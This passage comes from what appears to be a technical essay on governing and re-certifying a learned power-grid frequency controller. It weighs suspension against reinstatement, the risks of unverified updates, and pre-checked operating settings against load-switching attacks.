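Suspending the controller should be easier than reinstating it. Automatic triggers or a single operator on duty could suspend it, but reinstating it could require the grid operator and an independent reviewer to agree that the evidence is valid again. The developer should supply evidence but not make that decision, because it has a commercial interest in keeping the product in service.

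### Is re-certification too slow?

Gathering evidence for a changed controller may take weeks, while an attacker who has found a weakness in the old one can return the next day. Critics of re-certification can fairly argue that a valid certificate does not help customers if the controller keeps failing. That is a strong reason to stop using the old controller, but a weaker reason to skip checking its replacement.

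An unverified update can make a controller worse. Pan and colleagues' controller did worse against a learned opponent after training on random line disconnections, and ordinary retraining in the frozen-lake test removed most of the earlier safety. A hurried update could therefore fail against attacks that the previous version handled, and the old proof would no longer apply.

Operators can often respond faster by changing settings than by retraining the controller. Suppose they learn that the attacker can switch 120 MW of appliances instead of 100. The single-area bound rises from 0.24 to 0.28 Hz, before the allowance for delay, and the readings stay within the range that the verifier checked. If operators limit normal battery output to 130 MW instead of 150, the batteries have 70 MW in reserve and the gap left for load shedding is still 50 MW. The monitor would also have to switch earlier,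 at 59.81 Hz instead of 59.78. Engineers could prepare and check several such settings in advance, so that operators can apply them within minutes.

This won't work against every new attack. If intruders take over the batteries, no setting of the battery controller will help, and operators have to isolate the batteries and rely on other equipment. An unverified update is defensible only if both the existing controller and the backup are known to fail and waiting would probably do more harm than using the update. Even then, the update should have limited power and run behind a shield, and the operator should withdraw the certificate until someone has checked the new version.
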